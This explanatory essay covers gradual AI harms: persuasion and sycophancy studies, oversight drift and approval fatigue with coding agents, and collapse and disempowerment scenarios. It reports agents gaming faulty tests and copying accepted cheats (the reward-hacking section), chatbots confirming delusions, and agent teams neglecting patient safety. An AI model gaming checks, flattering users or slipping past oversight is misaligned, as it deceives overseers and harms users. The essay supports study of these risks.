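An AI writing assistant can influence people without arguing with them. For *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty. Some had an autocomplete tool that the researchers had biased towards one side. If someone typed "In my view", the tool might suggest finishing the sentence with a constitutional argument against executions.

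People who wrote with the biased tool ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote without it. Science News reports that the tool influenced even participants who accepted none of its suggestions, and that about three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. The same suggestions had less influence when people simply read them as text, so part of the effect comes from writing with them.

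A reviewer would have no grounds to reject a suggestion that finished a sentence with a common opinion, whichever side it took. But someone who counted the suggestions for each side across thousands of essays would see the slant immediately. An aggregate measure therefore works well here, provided somebody decides which issues to count and what balance to expect.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the tool's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the tool's influence. In September 2026, Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reported that a warning did help in conversations. They told people that models can follow instructions to persuade and may present information selectively, which reduced the change in opinion by about 48% in two experiments with 3,208 Americans.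 Also telling people which side the model would argue for gave no significant further protection.

The difference may arise because someone in a conversation can recognise an argument and think of a reply, while someone finishing their own sentence has no one to argue against and may come to treat the suggested thought as their own. The experiments also differed in their topics and methods, so testing this explanation would require giving both groups the same warning. A warning that halves the effect of one conversation may also do less by the hundredth, when users have stopped reading it.

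### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Influence can also change how people feel about the friends and relatives who might otherwise correct them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans. Most discussed personal matters, such as relationships and careers, with a chatbot every other day. Depending on the group, the chatbot affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. The rest used no chatbot.

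By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral chatbot. The difference is small, and the researchers had preregistered the measure as exploratory. The statistics suggest that satisfaction was lower partly because the sycophantic chatbot made people feel almost as well understood as their friends did, which made the friends seem less special.

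Several feared effects didn't appear. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group, showed no less intellectual humility and didn't rate themselves more favourably against the average person. The preference for the chatbot's advice emerged early and persisted, so it doesn't look like a harm that grows with every conversation. However, participants felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions.

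*Tailored to you* (2026), another study of repeated advice, found many effects whether or not the chatbot personalised its answers. Repeated use may therefore matter more than what the chatbot knows about the user. But personalisation did affect some outcomes, including how receptive people were to advice and how much they disclosed.

A company could make its chatbot less agreeable, but many customers might object. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to praise its objectivity.

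### Evidence from real conversations

Experiments on volunteers can't establish how often damaging patterns occur in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues looked for them in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had a language model read and rate the transcripts and summarise groups of similar ones.

The most common severe problem was potential for distorted beliefs, which the model rated as severe when, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. In some of the severe cases, users described ordinary events such as technical glitches, and Claude called them proof of a conspiracy. Users usually followed each confirmation with a larger claim, much as in Chandra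 and colleagues' model.

This rate measures potential for harm, and a transcript rarely shows what the user did afterwards. In 0.048% of conversations, users gave some sign of having adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. The true figure is probably higher, because people who act on bad advice may never return to report it. A few users recognised that something had gone wrong, including some who sent messages Claude had written for them and regretted it at once because the words weren't really theirs.

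Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time, which matters a great deal for harms that build up. Suppose everyone has 500 conversations a year. If the severe cases fall on users at random, about 32% of people will have at least one within the year:

1 − (1 − 0.00076)^500 ≈ 0.32

If instead they all involve people whose every conversation is like this, they affect only about 1 person in 1,300, and each of those people has 500 of them. The 0.076% figure is compatible with both extremes, and the truth must lie somewhere in between. A rare problem for many people would need different remedies from a constant problem for a few. Researchers could learn which is closer to the truth by following consenting users over several months.

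User ratings don't solve the problem, and training a chatbot to maximise them could make it worse. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true even when users had visibly taken on a false belief. Ratings fell below average only when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted or judged something against their own values. Sharma and colleagues also tested the kind of model that scores replies during training, and it neither strongly favoured nor strongly penalised potentially harmful replies.

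### Influence on people in power

The evidence on decision-makers is much thinner. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing steady influence on an individual's judgement. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them, one after another, with an AI adviser. Some advisers always argued for the right answer, and others always argued for the wrong one.

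When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the reliable adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. People generally began with high trust and lowered it only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

Ministers, like the participants without feedback, often can't tell whether they chose well. The results of a budget or a treaty may take years to appear, and nobody learns what would have happened under the alternative. An assistant with a consistent slant could therefore keep its influence for a long time. A biased AI can shift even very small judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided 300 times whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw a biased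 AI's answer each time. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and the experience increased their own bias.

Powerful people might also be more exposed to flattery. Chandra and colleagues suggest extending their model to leaders whose subordinates always agree with them. If nobody in the office dares to object, an agreeable chatbot removes one more source of correction. But most ministers have rivals, civil servants and journalists eager to point out their mistakes, which the people in these experiments did not. The size of the danger is unknown because the experiments tested students answering puzzles and volunteers judging faces, tasks very different from making government decisions.

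### Decay, attention and competing voices

AI conversations probably influence people less in everyday life than in experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and few voters would choose to spend 14 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. Messages usually differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports research in which personalised messages and long conversations did no better than a single basic argument. But *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message, so the value of conversation may depend on the topic and the method.

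People may also change their opinions without changing their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of models and types of conversation. The combinations that changed opinions most were not the ones that led the most people to act, for example by signing a petition. Supplying facts about an issue was among the best tactics for changing opinions but the worst for changing behaviour. A shift of a few points on an opinion scale is therefore a poor basis for predicting votes.

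AI can still change behaviour when it uses other arguments. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, an AI and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI, using facts about what a donation achieves, raised giving by 21.3 pence, while the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

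Rival campaigns can use equally persuasive models, which should cancel some of the influence. But opponents can't answer a private conversation they don't know about, as they could a television advertisement. Competition also does little if most people use the same few chatbots and those chatbots lean the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that chatbot companies could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models.

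Persuasion by AI can also do good. Conversations with chatbots have reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and cheap persuasion could help a small charity compete with a rich one. A check that blocked every persuasive reply would prevent these benefits and block most useful advice. The net effect also depends on what the conversation replaces. A person who would otherwise have spent that time on a partisan website may come away better informed, even if the chatbot argued for only one side.

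## Slow changes inside organisations that use AI

An organisation can become dangerous without anyone in it changing their mind about what is harmful. The caseworker in the benefits office still believed that wrongly refusing a claim did harm, but the agent was usually right and she had other work to do, so over a year she stopped reading most of the files.

This kind of organisational drift, which nobody decides on as a whole, differs from the accumulation of small harms. Every order for envelopes used up a little of the grant money, whereas skipping a file usually harms no one. Drift instead gradually raises the chance that a dangerous action will get through when one comes along, so it can disable a checkpoint that used to work well.

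### Standards that slip while nothing goes wrong

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings should have contained it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA and the company that made the boosters came to accept a known fault.

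Engineers designed the space shuttle's booster rockets on the assumption that hot gas would never damage the seals. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that it had eroded one. They studied the damage, concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety, and the flights continued. When later flights came back with worse damage, they widened the range they considered acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. People repeatedly explain a departure from the standard as an acceptable risk, until it becomes the new standard.

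Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed NASA's own procedures, rejecting the popular explanation that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. On her account, each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before it, much as each setting did to Quinn's self-torturer. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the booster company warned against flying in such cold weather, but by then years of safe flights counted against their warning.

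A good record is weak evidence when disasters are rare. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. If every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been:

0.96^24 ≈ 0.38

Even a 10% risk would have produced the same perfect record about 8% of the time.

When the benefits office reads fewer files, it also finds fewer mistakes. Suppose the agent recommends 400 decisions a month and gets 20 of them wrong. In January the caseworker reads all 400 and corrects 20. In June she reads 40 and corrects two. Unlike NASA's engineers, who inspected the boosters they recovered, she doesn't check the rest. A manager who counts corrections would conclude that the agent has become ten times more reliable, and could reasonably give the caseworker even more of other people's work.

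### Skills that fade

If the manager discovered the mistake, she could tell the caseworker to read every file again. But the caseworker may have become worse at judging claims through lack of independent practice, a loss of skill called *deskilling*. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (2026), a survey about lung procedures, lists automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without examining it) among the causes of deskilling.

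Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, because clinics routinely count the results. An endoscopist inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with fewer later cancers. AI tools can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

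Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

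This was an observational study, and the clinics changed in other ways at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but patients can differ in ways the records don't capture. Busier doctors may also have hurried. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

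One of the study's figures adds to the doubt. In the second period, examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% found without AI in the first period, even though AI raises detection in most randomised trials. A different mix of patients or a faster pace would have lowered detection in the second period both with and without AI. So would a loss of skill large enough that the tool only partly made up for it, and the study can't separate these explanations. It also found no change in the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind.

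A larger study in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so only changes within each row of the table can be compared.

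| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Both results may be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling could be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the tool, which would make it more like a lapse of attention than a lost ability. The Norwegian study also can't rule out a real decline, since the confidence interval for its experienced group extends down to a rate of about 23%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

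Even a temporary effect matters for a checkpoint, because reviewers need sound judgement while the AI is in use. That is the condition the Polish study measured.

### Approving by habit

A person who has to approve actions all day may stop looking at them, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue". In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence that they have stopped looking, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. The same users, however, reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits before starting work. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans.

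Anthropic's experiment with paid testers gives more direct evidence of decline. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while Anthropic's automatic classifier did equally well throughout. Part of the fall may have occurred because people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests. The testers also had no work of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its classifier. Even so, a decline is consistent with how people commonly respond to repeated prompts such as cookie notices.

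Users also rewrite the rules so that the agent asks less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that lets the agent run some commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had ever bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for this kind of command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Each of these choices is easy to defend when a user keeps having to approve the same harmless command.

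Users turn on automatic approval more often as they gain experience, which fits this pattern. Anthropic describes this as "a steady accumulation of trust", though it adds that some users may be adjusting the default to their preferences. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can replace approval if they are watching and the damage is slow, but it can't undo a payment the agent has already made.

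This decline does the most damage to checks that were good at the start, which are the ones people have the best reasons to trust. When testers went from catching 17% of dangerous commands to catching 5%, the share that got through rose from 83% to 95%, an increase of about one seventh. If an excellent reviewer goes from catching 99% to catching 90%, the share that gets through rises from 1% to 10%, a tenfold increase, even though her performance still looks impressive.

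Replacing a tired reviewer with a classifier removes boredom as a problem. It can also undo some earlier drift, since Anthropic's classifier mode sets aside the broadest rules that users had written for themselves. But people still decide what a classifier should block and how many false alarms they will tolerate, and they can gradually loosen those settings in response to complaints.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

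Organisations increasingly use teams of AI agents that read and build on each other's work. These agents can pick up bad habits from one another without being retrained. One such habit is *reward hacking*, which means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether it spreads this way in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

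Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code aimed at particular tests, and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't do the task as specified. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, or report the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer for the faulty test.

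Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their submissions, with each one labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The table combines several of the experiments, all of which used the same OpenAI model.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
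| No teammates' work, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a teammate's warning | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

In new teams with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had a bad example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The sentence accurately described how the system accepted work, but it was enough to weaken an explicit rule. Given that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

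The row about the AI reviewer is the most relevant to checks on single actions. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so it would have stopped almost all the damage if it had been the last check before the code went into use. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat.

The reviewer then has more cheats to catch. Suppose 10,000 agents submit work and the reviewer misses 1 cheat in 172. If 7% of the agents cheat, about 4 cheats get through. If 34% cheat, about 20 do. Any of these can then appear in the record as accepted work, where other agents are far more likely to copy it. One miss in 172 is too little data to estimate the error rate precisely, but at any given rate, the number of cheats that get through grows in proportion to the number attempted.

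Agents may copy a cheat because its acceptance looks like permission, or because it shows them how to pass a test that honest work can't pass. Vaid's results support both explanations. Changing only the label on the code changed how many agents copied it, so permission matters. Many agents also copied rejected code, which suggests that they copy a method partly because it works. In most offices, honest work can succeed, so cheating might spread less there.

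The habit also largely faded when agents lost the conversation in which they had picked it up. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and were still in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, one planted cheat spread until 30% of agents were cheating on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Employers can easily clear an agent's memory, which they can't do with staff.

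Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in this setting, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this result isn't a reason to rely on one company's models. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they measure how far cheating spreads once it has started, and are weaker evidence of how often it would start in a real company.

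### Problems that belong to nobody

An agent that would never copy another agent's cheating may still ignore a danger outside its own task. *Diffusion of responsibility* is the tendency of people in a group to do less about a problem because somebody else could deal with it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in teams of Claude models.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000. Both goals together were impossible. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the budget covers only 14 treatments:

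14 × $4,000 + 86 × $500 = $99,000

A program that kept to the budget would therefore miss at least half of the sepsis cases, so the agents had to choose between staying within the budget and saving more lives.

A single agent usually chose to catch more cases, but a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, often didn't. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two other models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. How a model behaves alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team of copies will behave on another task.

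The researchers had a model read the agents' transcripts to find out what went wrong. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they found it. Across all five models, the average gap on the sepsis task was 24 points, which shrank to 4 after the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. This is a statistical association, and the model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which may have biased its judgements. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

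Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to fix the teams. In several versions, a reviewer had to approve each programmer's part before it counted as finished, which is a per-action checkpoint. This did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped some models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this brought teams of every model back to about the level of a single agent.

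These teams had the weakness from the start rather than drifting into it, but the experiment suggests what can happen when an organisation gradually divides one person's job among many agents. Each agent may do its part competently while no one remains responsible for judging whether the whole is safe.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a public case of a government removing human checks and then issuing enormous numbers of small, harmful decisions. The scheme used simple automation, with no machine learning or AI agents, and its central calculation was a division by 26.

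Australians on welfare benefits had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office held figures for the whole year. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*, the Robodebt scheme spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost their job and claimed benefits until June, correctly reporting no income. Averaging would assign A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, so they would appear to have hidden income and to owe money.

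Before the scheme, officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to the Royal Commission's overview as quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). An officer could ask an employer for payslips before deciding whether there was a debt. Under the online version, launched in September 2016, the recipient had to explain the discrepancy, and if they didn't, the system could use the average. By that Christmas the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine.

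The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is roughly A$4,000 per person, which is tiny in a national budget but can ruin a family on benefits. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled all debts that relied on averaging, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised.

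A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day the report was published. The commission found that averaging gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, was dismayed by how little interest officials had taken in whether the scheme was legal. She found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide its lack of a legal basis, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

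Robodebt is an imperfect example of drift, because the government openly adopted it as a budget measure in 2015 and some officials hid what they knew. It does fit in other ways. The scheme grew out of a manual programme through a series of versions, and according to APO's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, it was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government kept it going for almost three more years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including better ways for frontline staff to give feedback on new programmes and for managers to respond to it.

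An officer checking each Robodebt notice could have prevented much of the harm by asking for payslips. Robodebt is therefore partly evidence for per-action checkpoints, since the harm followed their removal. But a checkpoint applies the organisation's standards and can't correct them. The error was in the department's method, so an officer who only checked whether each notice followed that method would have approved nearly all of them.

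### Organisations also learn

Organisations can avoid drift, and many notice it. Zhou's clinic at Stanford tried an AI detection tool for three months, found no improvement and stopped using it. The clinic also tracks each endoscopist's detection rate and helps those whose rates are low. A fall from 28% to 22% would show up in these figures even if every examination looked normal. Researchers could study deskilling in Poland and Norway because clinics there recorded these results. The benefits office has no comparable figure for how well its caseworker judges claims, but it could get one by auditing finished files or running a test with planted errors.

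Organisations don't always retain what they learn from an accident. NASA redesigned the booster joint after losing the shuttle Challenger, but in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, because a piece of insulating foam had struck the wing at launch. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years, and engineers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

Losing a skill does little harm if the skill only duplicates what a machine does, but people still need the skills that let them notice when the machine is wrong. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, and their bridges are no worse for it. If an AI tool is always available and finds more adenomas than an unaided doctor ever did, patients gain even if doctors become worse at finding them without it. But a caseworker who can no longer judge a claim can't check an AI agent that judges claims.

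### When drift becomes catastrophic

Drift usually harms people, such as patients whose growths a clinic misses or claimants whose valid claims an office refuses. But frequent errors show up in complaints, appeals and statistics, which give the organisation a chance to correct itself before the harm grows much larger.

When a check exists to prevent something very rare, an organisation can't easily tell from its record that the check has weakened. Suppose an AI agent at a power company proposes one disastrous action a year. A reviewer who stops 99% of such actions lets one through every century, on average. If her attention slips and she stops only 90%, she lets one through every ten years. The chance of five years without a disaster is about 95% in the first case and 59% in the second. The staff could easily work for years at ten times the original risk with a spotless record, as NASA did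 before Challenger.

The size of a disaster also depends on whether people can take over when the AI fails. The Norwegian doctors kept their skills after giving up the tool, but they had continued to examine patients while using it. A company that has laid off its experienced operators can't get them back during a blackout, so an outage that would once have lasted an afternoon could last for weeks.

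Drift is more dangerous in a thousand offices that rely on the same model than in one office. Offices with different weaknesses make different errors, and some will notice what others miss. But if they share a model and their reviewers have all stopped reading, one fault can pass every checkpoint on the same day. The evidence for this is indirect. The studies of endoscopists and coding agents measured losses that fell short of disaster, and the disasters happened in organisations that didn't use AI agents. Dependence on a model across so many offices would also weaken people's influence over society, even if the model never made a serious mistake.

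## Gradual loss of human influence over society

If thousands of offices no longer need people to do their work, people may lose some of their say in how society runs. Several researchers argue that this could end in an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects.

Most accounts of how AI could cause such a catastrophe describe a sudden event. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips kills everyone so that nobody can switch it off. With that machine, there would at least be some high-stakes actions for a checkpoint to block. Two more recent accounts describe catastrophes that grow out of ordinary events. In one, many smaller harms weaken society until it can't survive a shock it would once have survived. In the other, institutions that no longer need people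 gradually stop serving them, even if nothing breaks down.

### A society that can no longer absorb shocks

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts *decisive* risks, such as the paperclip machine, with *accumulative* ones. Under the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society's *resilience*, its ability to absorb a shock and recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

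Her illustration is set in 2040, and she calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of the harms that converge in it. Manipulation by AI has produced so many forgeries and so much personalised propaganda that public debate is nearly impossible. Insecurity has grown because criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Mass surveillance by both democratic and authoritarian governments has eroded trust and led people to censor themselves. The economy is unstable because automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. AI systems also infringe people's rights by routinely invading their privacy and singling some of them out for unfair scrutiny.

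Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to work together to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

In this scenario, the loss of resilience matters more than the size of the attack. Suppose that shocks twice as large are half as common, and that a society can absorb all shocks except those that come once a century. If it loses half of its capacity to absorb shocks, one it can't absorb will come every fifty years. If it loses nine-tenths, one will come every ten years, even though shocks are no larger or more frequent than before.

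One objection is that civilisations have often collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can now reach the whole world quickly, but most societies recovered from it, so it is weaker evidence that a global crisis would be permanent.

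### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their civilisation without any such crisis. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they depend on human work and thought.
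3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both of these influences weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so one that stops serving people can make the others serve them less.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and may even be unable to keep themselves alive.

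In the economy, people matter as workers and as customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Shops sell coffee because people have money to spend on it, and most people get that money by working. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, the money that paid workers will go elsewhere. Companies that insist on human decisions will lose business to those that don't. Expecting automation can also speed it up, because students have less reason to train for a job that AI may soon do, and employers have more reason to use AI when fewer skilled people are available.

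People might still get richer for a long time. If their total income doubled while the economy grew twentyfold, their share of it would fall by 90%. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. The disempowerment would become *absolute* if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford necessities.

One objection is that people could own shares in AI companies or live on taxes from them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, calls its economic argument "unconvincing as stated". Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership and redistribution could keep people prosperous, but doubt that prosperity would preserve their influence. They cite an essay by Millidge, who points out that English landowners were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Taxes on AI would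 help only as long as the state kept distributing the revenue.

Culture has depended on people to hold ideas and customs and pass them on. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI that writes, selects and spreads material could remove that limit. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, occasionally hostile persona named Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies would then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the persona survived partly because models could easily reproduce it.

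States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted educated workers and willing troops had reason to build schools and extend political rights. *Rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd. A government with automated forces would not face such refusals, and it might predict and prevent protests. Elections could continue while AI drafted the laws and officials relied on it to explain them.

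Kulveit and colleagues argue that damage can spread between these systems through the same connections that people usually expect to keep them in check, such as the state's regulation of business and voters' control of the state. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and so win looser rules and higher profits. Even successfully fixing a problem in one system can move it to another. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it prevents poverty, but citizens then depend on the state for money while the state no longer depends on them. If it regulates AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what voters read.

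People could gradually lose influence over society without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues write that this can happen even if every AI system does what its instructions specify. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds a different version of the argument more promising, in which the systems are somewhat misaligned with people's interests but don't seek power. This difference matters because a truly loyal AI adviser might warn people that they were losing influence and help them organise. But a company director who heeded the warning could still lose business to a rival who ignored it, so loyal advisers would help most where people could also agree on common rules. Today's chatbots sometimes give worse advice than a loyal adviser would, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams whose judgement AI has distorted might outcompete people who work without AI.

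### The older idea of structural risk

Researchers had already looked for dangers from AI that are nobody's fault. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents, because both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misuses a system or the system malfunctions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed also examining *structural risk*, which arises from how technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape technology.

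One example is Europe's railways before the First World War. The timetables interlocked, so governments had to decide quickly whether to mobilise, and had to mobilise fully or not at all. Some historians believe this helped turn a crisis into a huge war, even though the trains ran as intended.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car was involved in a fatal crash that its emergency brake could have prevented. The car detected the victim early enough, but engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and that the company's new chief executive would cut the project. A reviewer could have refused to let them turn it off, but one whose job depended on the same project might well have agreed.

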